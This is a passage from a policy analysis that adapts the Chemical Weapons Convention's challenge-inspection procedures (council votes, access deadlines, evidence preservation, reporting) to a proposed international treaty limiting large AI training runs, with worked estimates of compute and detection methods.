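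A council vote is a poor defence against espionage. A government that wanted to steal secrets would write a plausible request, and ambassadors could hardly distinguish it from an honest one, whether they had 12 hours or 96. The rules on access to the site give better protection. Under Part X of the Chemical Weapons Convention, no national of the requesting state may serve on the inspection team. The requesting state may send an observer only with the inspected state's consent, and even then the observer can go inside the perimeter only as far as the inspected state allows. Managed access also lets the inspected state cover equipment unrelated to the suspicion.

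Obstruction is the more familiar problem. Smithson describes an early routine inspection in the United States where the inspectors had brought the wrong plug adapter. American officials refused to lend them one or let them buy one at a nearby shop, saying it was not approved equipment. A government that resists even a routine inspection, under a treaty it helped to design, would probably not vote for an inspection when it or an ally was accused of illegal training. A green-light rule would give that government its easiest way to obstruct, because it could prevent the inspection by persuading other governments to do nothing.

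There is no comparable record of abusive challenge requests, but this is weak evidence because no country has ever made a challenge request. A red-light rule in an AI treaty might attract abuse that nobody has seen under the Convention. The treaty should still adopt the rule, because an abusive inspection does limited damage if the access rules work, while a blocked inspection lets a prohibited training run continue.

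### Councils of two, five and forty

The choice matters even more in a small council. The table applies the Convention's voting rules to councils of three sizes, assuming that the requesting and inspected states are both members but may not vote. For the green-light rule, it uses the two-thirds majority the Convention requires for ordinary decisions of substance.

| Members | Members able to vote | Votes needed to block (red-light) | Can they block? | Votes needed to approve (green-light) | Can they approve? |
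|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2 | Never | 2 | Never |
| 5 | 3 | 4 | Never | 4 | Never |
| 40 | 38 | 30 | Yes, unless 9 or more hold back | 27 | Yes, unless 12 or more hold back |

The council in the MIRI draft would begin with two members, the United States and China. When one accuses the other, no one is left to vote, so the default rule decides the case. Every inspection goes ahead under a red-light rule, and none does under a green-light rule. Letting the two states vote would not help much, because blocking or approving an inspection would take both votes. The requesting state could always prevent a block, and the inspected state could always prevent an approval.

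A council of five has the same problem, because blocking an inspection would take four votes and only three members could vote. Under the Convention's formula, a council with fewer than eight members can never block an inspection if both states sit on it. With eight members, all six of the others would have to vote to block.

Drafters who want a small council to have a real power to block should count the majority only among the members entitled to vote. In a council of five, the three neutral members could then stop a frivolous request if they were unanimous. If the United States and China were the only members, there would be no neutral members to vote, so the treaty should drop the blocking vote and limit abuse another way, for example by allowing each country six requests a year. A quota would stop a government from keeping its rival's data centres under constant inspection, and nobody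 would have to judge the other side's motives. It would have to be large enough that a cheat could not wait for the requests to run out.

A council of forty would work much like the OPCW's. Nine members, not counting the two states in dispute, are enough to keep an inspection from being blocked, so any sizeable alliance could do this. Under the green-light rule, twelve members could prevent an inspection without voting against it.

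### Penalties for abusive requests

The Convention discourages abuse mainly through penalties after an inspection. Article IX obliges states not to make unfounded requests. When the Council reviews the final report, it must address any concern that the request fell outside the Convention's scope or abused the right to ask for an inspection. If it finds abuse, it must also consider whether the requesting state should pay some of the costs. Both states may take part in this review, although neither could join the blocking vote.

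These penalties are mild. The Council only has to consider making the requesting state pay, and the article sets no scale of charges. If the Convention's general voting rule applies, a conclusion that a state abused its right needs 28 votes, so 14 members can prevent it by abstaining. A persistent abuser risks more. The Council can ask it to correct its conduct within a set time, and if it fails, the Conference can restrict its rights under the Convention.

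The test-ban treaty is more specific about penalties. If its Council rejects a request as frivolous or abusive, or ends an inspection for the same reason, it can make the requesting state pay for the preparations. It can also suspend, for a period, that state's right to request inspections or to serve on the Council.

For AI, suspending a government's right to request inspections is a more useful penalty than making it pay for one. The cost would hardly deter a government that hoped to learn how a rival trains its models, but losing the right would leave it unable to check on that rival. In a two-member council, the accused state would never vote for its own suspension, so the treaty would need to give the decision to someone else, such as a panel of judges from other countries.

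Penalties can also discourage honest requests. Asada suggests in Thakur and Haru that the possibility of having to pay might affect whether a state asks for an inspection at all. Governments already fear that an inspection will find nothing, and a penalty for asking would add to that fear. An AI treaty should state that a clean report is not in itself evidence of abuse, and should penalise a requesting state only if it knew that its accusation was false or used the inspection to collect unrelated secrets.

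## From notice to entry, up to five days

If the Executive Council does not block an inspection, the inspectors set off, and the inspected state learns which site they want to see. Under Part X of the Chemical Weapons Convention, the state can then take about five days to let them in.

### The timetable

The table shows the latest permitted time for each step, assuming the Director-General gives the inspected state the minimum 12 hours' notice before inspectors reach the point of entry.

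| Step | Hours after arrival | Hours after notice |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors arrive at the point of entry | 0 | 12 |
| Inspected state begins recording vehicles that leave the site | 12 | 24 |
| Inspected state accepts the requested perimeter or proposes another | 24 | 36 |
| Inspectors reach the site | 36 | 48 |
| Talks about the perimeter end | 108 | 120 |
| Inspectors enter | 108 | 120 |

The inspected state has 36 hours to bring the inspectors to the site. The two sides then have up to 72 hours there to negotiate the perimeter, the line around the area to be inspected. These two periods make up the 108-hour limit for entry, and the 12 hours' notice brings the total to 120 hours, or five days.

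The fictional case in Tucker's 2002 workshop shows how a government could use all of this time. The United States requests an inspection of a chemical complex in an invented country at 7:45 a.m. on a Monday. Four inspectors land at 5 p.m. on Tuesday. Local officials keep them at the point of entry until the other 26 have landed and the officials have examined the equipment. The two sides agree on a perimeter at 9 p.m. on Wednesday, and the team reaches the site at 2 a.m. on Thursday. By 5 a.m. the inspectors have had their briefing, and there is nothing left to negotiate. The officials then tell them they cannot enter until 5 a.m. on Sunday, exactly 108 hours after the first four landed and about 141 hours after the request.

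Part X requires access "as soon as possible", with 108 hours as the outer limit, so the officials' reading is doubtful. But the workshop's summary calls the 108 hours both a right and a guideline, and reports that the US Department of Defense considered them an absolute right. A government may have honest uses for the time, such as finding out who owns the site or protecting unrelated secrets.

An AI treaty should allow the 72 hours only while the two sides disagree about the perimeter. Once they agree, entry should follow within a few hours. Drafters should keep the rule that the clock starts when the first inspectors land. In the workshop's case, the last ten inspectors landed almost 26 hours after the first four, and waiting for them would have added another day.

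### Drawing the perimeter

The requesting state draws the first perimeter. It must run at least 10 metres outside any building and must not cut through an existing security fence. The inspected state can propose a different line, but it must enclose the whole requested area and should normally stay close to it. The inspectors may use location-finding equipment to check that their hosts have brought them to the right place.

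If the two sides still disagree after 72 hours at the site, the inspected state's proposed perimeter becomes final. This gives a government a small reward for holding out, though it must still give access inside the requested perimeter. The workshop participants pointed out that a wider perimeter keeps inspectors further from sensitive buildings during the talks and gives a cheating state more places to hide what it has moved out of those buildings.

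A line on a map is a poor fit for AI training, because an operator could split a training run between several data centres linked by fast cables. The workshop participants understood the Convention to require a single continuous line, even around a site with separate parts. An AI treaty should allow a request to cover several buildings and the network links between them. The definition in the draft by Scher and colleagues would help, because it counts chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, have connections faster than 25 gigabits a second between machines, or work together over a network.

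### Watching the exits

Exit monitoring is meant to stop the inspected state from removing evidence while the inspectors wait. Within 12 hours of the inspectors' arrival in the country, the state must start recording every vehicle that leaves the site, for example with traffic logs or video. The inspectors take over when they reach the perimeter. They can inspect departing vehicles, subject to limits that protect unrelated secrets. They can also take air, soil and waste-water samples in a band up to 50 metres wide outside the perimeter.

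Up to two days can pass after notice before an inspector reaches the gate. For the first 24 hours, nobody has to watch the exits. For the next 24, the inspected state may be the only one watching, and according to Tucker, the OPCW considered this self-monitoring "utterly lacking in credibility".

Even then, inspectors may not search people or private cars leaving the site. During one trial inspection at a chemical plant, dozens of vehicles left at a shift change, so the inspectors concentrated on tankers and on lorries carrying drums. That made sense when the evidence was tonnes of chemicals, but the workshop participants noted that incriminating documents could have left in someone's car.

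An AI model could also be carried out of the site. A model with 500 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Someone could also send it over a 25-gigabit-per-second connection in a little over five minutes, bypassing the gate. Exit monitoring would still be worth copying for chips, which are bulky and leave by lorry. The MIRI draft, which requires access within 24 hours, also lets officials inspect people as they leave, but this would not stop anyone from sending a file over a network.

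### Faster entry to declared sites

The limits are much shorter at sites that the inspected state has already declared. At declared weapons stores, weapons production plants and many industrial plants, the inspectors must reach the perimeter within 24 hours of arriving in the country. The briefing and the discussion of their plan may then take at most three hours, so they are inside within 27 hours of arrival, or 39 hours from notice if the state receives the minimum 12 hours' notice. At declared laboratories and test sites built mainly to develop chemical weapons, access can take up to 12 hours from arrival at the perimeter, which makes 48 hours from the same minimum notice.

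Most of the time saved comes from shorter negotiations over the perimeter. The declaration already fixes a boundary, so the two sides have little to argue about if the requested area lies within it.

An AI treaty could gain even more from declarations. The MIRI draft would require clusters above its 16-chip limit to be in declared facilities. It also suggests that inspectors be able to reach each facility within 12 hours from an international airport. If the treaty also copied the three-hour limit on briefings, inspectors would be inside a declared data centre 15 hours after landing and 27 hours after notice.

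The long timetable would then apply only to undeclared buildings, where delay should do less harm. An undeclared cluster above the limit would itself break the treaty, so inspectors would only have to find the chips, not establish what they had computed.

### Refusals, warrants and a presidential exemption

All these deadlines depend on the inspected state's cooperation. Article IX of the Convention obliges the state to admit the inspectors but gives them no means to force entry. If officials keep the team at the airport, the state violates the Convention, but the inspectors still can't inspect the site.

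Domestic law may also restrict the access a government can give. Part X requires the government to allow the greatest possible access, taking into account its constitutional rules on property and searches. This provision does not extend the 108 hours, and the government may not use those rules to conceal a breach. If it limits access, it must make every reasonable effort to settle the suspicion by other means.

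Tucker's participants explained that in the United States, an owner who refuses to let inspectors in can force the government to obtain a criminal warrant. If a site has three owners and all refuse, the government needs three warrants. Most other countries did not require a criminal warrant. The US law that implements the Convention has separate sections on warrants and constitutional rights, according to GovInfo's *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation*.

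This could be awkward for a data centre, where one company may own the building, another the chips, and a third the model in training. A treaty could avoid much of the problem by requiring each country to license its large data centres and make consent to inspection a condition of the licence. For undeclared buildings, a country would need a judge available at any hour.

The broadest obstacle is the exemption in section 6727 of Title 22 of the US Code, which Congress enacted on 21 October 1998. According to the official text on GovInfo, it lets the president deny a request to inspect any facility in the United States after determining that the inspection "may pose a threat" to national security interests. The power appears to remain in force, since PolicyRisk's *National Security Exception*, a copy of the section last updated in April 2026, has the same wording.

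The section requires the president to determine only that a threat is possible, and it does not require the government to offer inspectors another way to settle the suspicion. It covers facilities "in the United States", so on its face it does not extend to American bases abroad, which are also open to challenge inspections.

Part X also gives the inspected state a right to protect national security, but only through measures taken while it provides access. It can cover a secret machine, for instance, but it cannot close the whole site. An AI treaty should copy this limited right and require each country, before it joins, to repeal or amend any law that goes further. Otherwise, a government could call almost any advanced data centre a national security site and refuse entry.

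### How much training fits into five days

Even if everyone keeps to the timetable, a large cluster can complete a prohibited training run before the inspectors enter. The length of the run depends on the number of chips, their peak speed, and their utilisation, which is the share of that peak they achieve in practice. Utilisation is well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from each other.

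The MIRI draft lists an H100's speed as 989 trillion operations a second. At 40% utilisation, the chip performs about 396 trillion useful operations a second, so reaching 10^24 FLOP takes about 702,000 chip-hours. Dividing this by the number of chips gives the length of the run in hours. The table shows the results for other utilisation rates.

| Utilisation | 1,000 chips | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips | Chips needed to finish in 120 hours |
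|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 59 days | 140 hours | 14 hours | 11,700 |
| 30% | 39 days | 94 hours | 9 hours | 7,800 |
| 40% | 29 days | 70 hours | 7 hours | 5,900 |
| 50% | 23 days | 56 hours | 6 hours | 4,700 |

At 40% utilisation, a cluster of about 5,900 chips could start a run when the notice arrived and finish it by the time the inspectors entered. At 20%, it would need about 11,700 chips, which is still a modest number for a company that trains frontier models. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably locate data centres with around 10,000 H100s, but are unsure whether they can locate those with 1,000. Many of the sites a government could find and name in a request would therefore be large enough to finish such a run within the five days.

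Inspectors could have less time than these figures suggest, for two reasons. First, an H100 works about twice as fast in an 8-bit format, and the draft counts every operation whatever its format. A developer who used 8-bit would therefore reach the ceiling in half the time, and could reach it in 120 hours with about 2,900 chips. Second, the ceiling is ten times lower for further training of an existing model. About 590 chips could reach that lower ceiling in 120 hours, using the 16-bit format at 40% utilisation.

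A run may already be under way when the notice arrives. A cluster of 1,000 chips can do about 17% of a prohibited run in 120 hours, so it could finish any run that was already at least 83% complete. An operator at 90% might prefer to stop and point out that the run never passed 10^24 FLOP. The operator would still have broken the draft's rule that runs above 10^22 FLOP need approval, but that is a less serious charge.

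Shortening the timetable helps against small and medium-sized clusters. If inspectors entered a declared data centre 27 hours after notice, 10,000 chips at 40% utilisation could complete only about 38% of a run by then. But 100,000 chips could finish the run in seven hours, and no inspection team could reliably cross the world and enter a building that quickly. To prevent a cluster that large from finishing, the treaty would have to make the operator stop the run before the inspectors arrived.

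### What is left after five days

A finished run would matter less if the inspectors could still prove that it had happened. The table compares the main kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | Likely condition after five days | What it could establish |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical residues | Cleaning may leave traces in soil, drains or equipment | A particular chemical was present |
| AI chips | Hard to remove in large numbers without being noticed | The site had enough capacity for the run |
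| Power records | Likely to survive if the electricity supplier keeps its own copy | When the site was working hard, and for how long |
| Computing logs | Easy to delete or alter unless someone else has a copy | Which jobs ran, and how large they were |
| Model files | Easy to copy elsewhere and erase | A trained model existed, and how large it was |

Chemical inspectors have an advantage because they can test for a weapon's breakdown products as well as the weapon itself, though they may find neither. In the workshop's case, the inspectors took a few samples, found no chemical on the Convention's two most tightly controlled lists, and left with several questions unresolved.

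Chips are the digital evidence most likely to survive. At eight chips to a server, 5,900 chips fill about 740 servers, which would be difficult to move past cameras and inspectors. The MIRI draft would also require 14 days' notice before anyone moved AI chips and forbid destroying them without oversight, so a large unexplained gap in the register would itself be evidence. But finding the chips would not show what they had been used for, because a data centre used to train an illegal model can contain the same hardware as one used to answer customers' questions.

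Power records can help show what the chips were doing. If a building drew close to its maximum power for three days, its chips were probably busy throughout, but they might have been running a finished model for customers rather than training one. Network records would help distinguish the two, because training with 2025 methods required much faster communication between chips than running a finished model did.

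Logs and model files would be the most direct evidence of whether a prohibited training run took place, but they are also the easiest evidence for a guilty operator to destroy. Five days is ample time to delete them unless someone outside the operator's control holds copies. Inspectors might then be able to show that the site could have carried out a prohibited run and was busy at the right time, but not that the run took place.

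### Preserving the evidence and halting the run

An AI treaty therefore needs a digital counterpart to exit monitoring. It would require the inspected state and the site's operator to keep hardware, records and model files unchanged from the moment of notice. It would also halt large training jobs at the site until the inspectors have entered and secured the evidence.

Under the MIRI draft treaty, a country that discovers an illegal training run must stop it, and operators must switch off AI hardware whose use the treaty's technical body cannot verify. But the article on challenge inspections does not require anyone to preserve logs or model files during the hours before inspectors get access.

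The preservation duty could require the operator to turn off all deletion when the notice arrives, including automatic deletion of old logs. Within an hour, the operator would send the secretariat a list of its stored files with a digital fingerprint of each, a short code calculated from the file's contents. The code does not reveal the contents, but changing the file produces a different code. When the inspectors arrive, they would recalculate the codes and look for files that have changed or disappeared. New log entries could go into separate files so that the site can keep working.

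This has the same weakness as a state recording its own traffic, because a dishonest operator could delete files before making the list. Declared data centres could guard against this by sending fingerprints of their logs to the secretariat every day. At an undeclared site, the duty would probably do little more than give the council a second breach to consider. That could still be useful, because it may be easier to prove that someone wiped a disk after the notice than to prove what was on it.

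The operator would save the current state of each large training job and halt it within an hour. In that hour, 100,000 chips at 40% utilisation could complete about a seventh of a prohibited run. An innocent operator could later resume from the saved copy, and inspectors could examine it.

Stopping and restarting a long training run is practical, because developers already save copies of the model at intervals to resume after a hardware failure. The MIRI draft also lets its technical body pause an approved run and later allow it to continue. A halt after a challenge would be harder to enforce, because a foreign government's accusation would arrive without warning and the operator might be much less willing to comply.

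The direct cost of idle chips is bearable. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If a chip lasts four years, five idle days use up about $107 of its value, or roughly $1.1 million for a cluster of 10,000. The operator would also lose revenue, pay staff who could not work, and perhaps release its next model late. Keeping every file could conflict with privacy laws that require companies to delete customers' data, so the treaty would need an exception for the length of the inspection.

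Switching off the entire site would be far more disruptive, because customers would lose the services that run there. The halt should therefore cover training only. One way to enforce this is to limit the speed of communication between chips, which the MIRI draft suggests for preventing large-scale training while allowing permitted services.

The halt would also depart from the Convention. Under Part X, exit monitoring may not unreasonably hamper or delay a facility's normal operation, whereas a training halt would deliberately interrupt it. A rival could request inspections to slow a competitor down. With a quota of six requests a year, it could stop the same cluster for 30 days if each halt lasted 120 hours. The total would be closer to a week if inspectors entered declared data centres within 27 hours and each halt ended once they had copied the records they needed.

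## What inspectors may see, and when they must report

Under Part X of the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors have 84 hours to inspect the site once they are inside the perimeter, unless the inspected state agrees to more. The state can cover equipment that it considers sensitive and unrelated to the suspicion, which at a data centre could mean the computers themselves.

### Eighty-four hours on site

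The 84 hours start when the inspected state provides access and end when the team leaves the site. The definitions in the OPCW's official text of the Convention exclude briefings before and after the inspection from the count. Talks about the perimeter don't count either, because they come before access. If the state gets the minimum notice and takes the full 108 hours to open the site, and the inspectors then use all 84, they leave eight and a half days after the notice is given.

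Time spent arguing about access inside the perimeter counts toward the inspection's time limit. The inspectors and the state negotiate access to each building, the taking of samples and the information the state will provide, and the inspectors must start with the least intrusive methods they find acceptable. A state could let the inspectors in on time and then spend a day arguing about one room. An AI treaty should pause the time limit whenever the state withholds a room or record that the inspectors have asked for. The Convention has a similar rule for investigations of alleged chemical attacks. If inspectors can't safely reach an area, Part XI extends the inspection until they can.

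Inspectors may examine any records they consider relevant and interview staff, but government representatives attend the interviews and can object to questions. If the team leader insists that a question is relevant, it goes to the government in writing. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think that interviews and whistleblower programmes are likely to be effective for AI agreements. But an engineer who had worked on a secret training run would be unlikely to admit it in front of an official, so an AI treaty should let inspectors speak to staff alone.

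The inspected state's representatives normally take the samples and photographs, at the inspectors' request. This is a poor model for copying computer files, because the official making the copy could hand over an altered log. Inspectors of AI training should make the copies themselves.

If the inspected state accepts the requesting state's observer, the observer may contact the requesting state's embassy at any time during the inspection. The inspectors must keep the observer informed of their findings and consider the observer's recommendations. The requesting state can therefore learn the findings days before any report appears. In an AI case, this would let a rival government follow what inspectors find inside a data centre. The observer should still be able to make recommendations, since the requesting state may know which building matters, but the inspectors should tell the observer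 only whether they are getting the access they asked for.

### When the computers are the evidence

Paragraph 48 of Part X lets a state protect confidential information unrelated to chemical weapons, for example by covering equipment "such as computer or electronic systems" and logging computers off. These measures are reasonable at a chemical plant, where a computer may hold the recipe for a new drug and most of the evidence is in tanks and pipes.

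At a data centre, the same clause would let the state hide the evidence. Limiting it to computers "not related to prohibited training" would not help much, because inspectors can't tell which computers are related until they have examined them. Under the Convention, the state can show that a covered object is not part of a violation by lifting part of the cover or letting inspectors look into the room from the doorway, but inspectors can't tell what a server has computed by looking at it.

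An AI treaty could adapt the list as follows.

| Protection in Part X | Version for an AI treaty |
|---|---|
| Remove sensitive papers from offices | Keep, except for papers about computing jobs and chip purchases |
| Cover equipment, including computers | Drop for AI chips, network switches, storage and power meters |
| Log off computers | Drop, because inspectors need the logs and a running job could be lost |
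| Limit chemical analysis to whether listed chemicals are present | Limit computer analysis to the size, dates and type of each job |
| Let inspectors choose a sample of buildings | Let them choose random samples of servers and log entries |
| Admit only individual inspectors to some areas | Keep |

The limit on chemical analysis is the most useful precedent. A laboratory that reports only whether a nerve agent is present reveals nothing about the plant's other products. Inspectors of AI training could similarly bring an isolated computer with a program that both sides had approved. The program would read the operator's logs and files on site and report only how many chips each job used, when it ran, how many operations it performed and whether it was training. The computer would stay behind when the inspectors left, so they could not take the model or its training data.

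Scher and Thiergart describe a related method for testing another country's model, in which a protected area of a chip runs only code that both governments have approved, and neither sees the other's secrets. They warn that existing AI chips may not withstand attacks by a well-resourced state, which is a reason to put the inspectors' program on a separate computer under guard.

The parties would have to approve this computer long before any inspection. Part II of the Convention's Verification Annex lets the inspected state check the team's equipment at the point of entry and exclude anything that does not match the approved description. The program would also depend on the preservation duty, because its results would be useless if the operator fed it false logs.

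### Reports after 72 hours, 20 days and 30 days

Before leaving, the inspectors give the inspected state their preliminary findings in writing and go through them with its officials. This meeting must finish within 24 hours of the end of the inspection. The inspected state therefore sees the findings before the Executive Council does.

The inspection team must submit a preliminary report within 72 hours of returning to its usual workplace. The Director-General then sends it to both states and the Council. The inspected state must receive a draft of the final report within 20 days of the end of the inspection. It can point out confidential information unrelated to chemical weapons and propose changes. The Technical Secretariat adopts those changes where possible, at its own discretion.

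The final report is due within 30 days of the end of the inspection. If every step takes as long as the rules allow, the report arrives between 38 and 39 days after notice. The copy of the 30-day rule in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* is missing several words and makes no sense, but the official text is clear.

In their report, the inspectors summarise the facts and their access in general terms, and assess how far that access let them do their job. They put detailed information about the suspicion in an appendix that stays with the Secretariat. They leave it to the Council to decide whether the state broke the treaty.

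In an AI case, the assessment of access could matter more than the rest of the report. It might record that the operator opened every hall but withheld the logs for the first week of March. An AI treaty should require inspectors to list each refusal, with the date of the request and the state's reason for refusing. It should also require the main report to estimate the number of operations, with a range, because ambassadors could not tell from a general summary whether the training had exceeded a 10^24 FLOP limit.

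### Eleven months in Douma

No challenge inspection has tested these deadlines, so the best available comparison is the Fact-Finding Mission's investigation of the 2018 attack on Douma. The table uses dates from the OPCW's *Report of the Fact-Finding Mission Regarding the Incident of Alleged Use* (2019).

| Date | Event | Days after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April 2018 | Attack | 0 |
| 14 April | Team enters Syria | 7 |
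| 21 April | First visit to an attack site | 14 |
| 3 May | Team returns to headquarters | 26 |
| 22 May | First laboratory results | 45 |
| 6 July | Interim report | 90 |
| December | Engineering studies arrive | 238–268 |
| 8 February 2019 | Second set of laboratory results | 307 |
| 1 March 2019 | Final report | 328 |

Access accounts for only 14 of the 328 days. The team spent half of that time in Damascus, waiting for Douma to become safe. Syrian and Russian officials warned of mines, explosives and armed men still in the town, and the United Nations security department agreed. On 17 April, a UN team that had gone ahead to check the route came under fire. The next day, the Director-General told the Council he did not know when the inspectors could enter (OPCW, 2018).

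Although this delay was short, the team permanently lost evidence because of it. The dead had already been buried when the team arrived. The team asked Syria about exhuming the bodies, and Syria replied with conditions. The Secretariat then dropped the idea because so much time had passed. Without samples from the bodies, the team could not link the victims' symptoms to a specific chemical. The report cites studies in which several signs of chlorine exposure in the body disappeared within one to three days.

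Laboratory work also explains some of the delay, though it is hard to say how much. The team brought back 129 samples and chose 31 for the first round of analysis. Those results arrived 19 days after the team returned. Results from a second round of 13 samples did not arrive until February 2019, but the report says only that these samples were sent out "at a later stage", so the laboratories may have had them for weeks or months.

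The team spent much of the remaining time consulting experts. To determine whether two gas cylinders had fallen through the roofs where they were found, specialists in engineering, ballistics and metallurgy modelled the impacts using different methods. This caution was sensible, as governments disputed almost everything about the case. But toxicologists first appear in the mission's timeline in September, and engineers in October. The only entry between the interim report in July and the end of August is the arrival of Syria's comments. A deadline would probably have made the team consult the engineers sooner.

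It could not have made the investigation complete in 30 days. A final report would have been due on 2 June, counting from the team's return. By then the team had its first laboratory results but no engineering studies, so the report could have described chemical traces but not how the cylinders got there.

In its final report, the team found "reasonable grounds" to conclude that someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, as a weapon. It did not say who, because assigning blame was outside its mandate, as DW's *OPCW confirms chemical attack in Syria* (2019) explained. Syria and Russia still disputed the findings after eleven months of work. Syria sent technical objections ten days after the report, Russia followed in April, and the OPCW (2019) circulated replies to both in May.

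### Reconstructing a training run

AI inspectors would also arrive after the event. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) distinguishes between monitoring chips as they work and auditing declared training runs afterwards. An audit can catch a false declaration, but it has nothing to check if the operator never declared the run. Of the eight proposals for AI agreements that the paper compares, six include challenge inspections, but only three include rerunning declared work.

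The table shows what each method would need. The times are rough estimates for a cluster of 10,000 chips.

| Method | Time | What must already exist | What it can show about a past run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | 8 hours | Nothing | The site had enough capacity |
| Power records | Hours | Stored readings, at least two a second to recognise training | When the chips were busy, and perhaps whether they were training |
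| Network records | 1–2 days | Stored traffic data | Which chips worked together |
| Workload logs | 1–3 days | Logs, with copies the operator can't alter | Which jobs ran, and how large they were |
| Rerunning declared work | Days to weeks | Code, data, saved model states and a trusted data centre | Whether the declared jobs were genuine |
| Checking chips' electric current | Hours | Sensors on the chips and a recording of every declared type of job | Whether the chips did undeclared work |

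Scher and Thiergart think inspectors with physical access could start counting chips immediately. If each server holds eight chips and takes two minutes to check, five pairs of inspectors would need about 8 hours to check 10,000 chips. Checking 100,000 chips would take them 83 hours, almost the entire inspection, so they should check a random sample instead.

**Power records.** In large training runs, thousands of chips repeat the same step in unison, so the site's power use rises and falls in a rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a method that tracks this rhythm. In simulated data, it detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a 1% false alarm rate. The best disguise was to vary the amount of work in each step, which hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations. Over a full day, the method still detected at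 least 87% of these runs. In small-scale tests, the disguise also required roughly two to four times as much computation to get the same result, which would push a prohibited run further over the limit.

These results are promising, but they come from simulations and require a meter that takes at least two readings a second. Many electricity suppliers store only one reading every 15 or 30 minutes, which is far too infrequent to show the rhythm. Inspectors could install a faster meter when they arrived, but it would not capture a run that had already finished.

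Power records are also a weak guide to the amount of computation. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports tests on Nvidia A100 chips in which an operator could hide computation equal to at least 41% of the machine's declared capacity. When the verifier could rerun declared work under the tightest restrictions, the most an operator could hide fell to 5.9%. If these shares also applied to the peak speed of 10,000 H100s, an operator could complete a hidden, prohibited training run in about three days at 41% and about 20 days at 5.9%.

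Inspectors can examine switches and cables on arrival to see whether the chips could have trained together, but they need traffic data from the time to learn whether the chips did. Logs are more useful still, because inspectors can use them to work out what the chips were used for, which Scher and Thiergart call "compute accounting". If the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a prohibited run, the site is cleared.

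A cluster of 10,000 chips provides 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days, and a prohibited run needs about 702,000 of them at 40% utilisation. To rule out such a run, inspectors would have to account for just over 90% of the chip-hours. With 100,000 chips, they would have to account for just over 99%, so a gap of even 1% in the logs could hide a run.

A dishonest operator could fill gaps in its declaration with invented jobs, so inspectors can rerun randomly chosen parts of the declared work. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) explains that this tests whether a declared job produces the results the operator claims. A second check has to establish that nobody could have produced a convincing declaration without doing the work, for example by joining pieces of different training runs and presenting them as one.

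Inspectors need to rerun only a small part of the declared work. If a tenth of it is invented and they choose 30 segments at random, they have a 96% chance of picking at least one false segment (1 − 0.9^30). If each segment is an hour's work for 1,000 chips, and rerunning it takes as long as the original, the test needs 30,000 chip-hours. About 360 chips could finish it during the 84 hours on site, or 63 chips in the 20 days before the draft report. But on a cluster of 100,000 chips, a developer could conceal a prohibited run with invented jobs that made up only 1% of the declared work. Inspectors would then need about 300 segments for a similar chance, and 625 chips to finish in 20 days.

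The inspectors must also time each segment, because an operator could otherwise hide computation by overstating how long legitimate jobs took. The biggest obstacle is finding a place to do this work. Scher and Thiergart say it needs a data centre that every party trusts not to leak the code and data, which they call "a tall order". The parties would have to build this data centre before the first inspection.

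Sensors can measure the electric current that feeds each chip and compare it with recordings of declared jobs. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) found that this works only if the recordings cover every declared type of job. When one was missing, the check either raised false alarms or failed without any sign. The check also couldn't distinguish hidden training from work unrelated to AI, so an alarm shows only that a chip did something undeclared. The sensors must be in place during the run, so the method can't help inspectors who arrive afterwards at an unmonitored site.

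### Answers that need earlier monitoring

Without earlier monitoring, inspectors can still establish how many chips a site has, how they are connected and roughly how much electricity the building used. With luck, they could also find an honest engineer, intact logs or the model itself. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter per token, or fragment of text, in the training data. By that rule, training a model with 500 billion parameters, all of them active at each step, passes 10^24 FLOP after about 330 billion tokens. If inspectors found such a model and evidence of how much text it was trained on, they could estimate the size of the run without logs.

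*Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests requiring a declared training history for any model in large-scale use. Inspectors who found such a model without one would then have evidence of a breach, even if the logs were gone.

If the operator has deleted the files and nobody talks, inspectors can answer two questions only with equipment that was there during the run. They need fast power readings or stored network data to tell whether the chips were training a model or running one for customers. Working out how many operations the chips performed requires logs that the operator could not alter, backed by reruns.

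Some of this equipment, such as power meters, is already on sale, but much of it is not. Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that most of the methods they examined needed years of research. One of the more promising was to place a tamper-resistant processor beside each AI chip, where it could save snapshots of the chip's memory. They thought engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips.

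An AI treaty can copy the Convention's reporting deadlines if it does not make the report wait for every test. The preliminary report should give the chip count and list the missing records and refused requests, all of which the inspectors will know when they leave the site. The final report should come out on day 30 even if some reruns are unfinished, and the Secretariat can send the late results to the Council in a supplement.

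## From report to finding, the step without a deadline

After the inspectors deliver their final report, governments take over the case. Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention covers this stage in four short paragraphs, none of which sets a time limit in hours or days.

### What the Council must do with a report

The Director-General must promptly send the final report to the requesting state, the inspected state, the Executive Council and all other members. The two states can add their own assessments, and other members can send comments. In the OPCW's official text, paragraph 22 requires the Council to review the report "as soon as it is presented". The Council must also "address any concerns" about whether a breach occurred, whether the request was within scope and whether it was abusive.

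The words "as soon as it is presented" set only when the review starts. The Council could meet the next morning, hear both states, adjourn for six months and still comply. It can also "address" a concern without answering yes or no, and Article IX doesn't require it to vote.

Under paragraph 23, if the Council "reaches the conclusion" that further action may be necessary, it must take appropriate measures, which can include recommendations to the Conference of the States Parties. If it reaches no conclusion, it has no such duty. Under paragraph 24, the Council reports the outcome to the next session of the Conference. This is the closest the procedure comes to setting a date, but the next session could mean the first one after the Council has finished. Under paragraph 25, the Conference considers any recommendations, again with no time limit.

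Adding a deadline to Article IX now would be very difficult, because an amendment needs the votes of a majority of all members and fails if any member votes against it. The Council could put a timetable in its own rules of procedure with the Conference's approval, but it could later change those rules with the same approval. Drafters of an AI treaty should therefore put the deadline in the original treaty.

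### Twenty-eight votes and no veto

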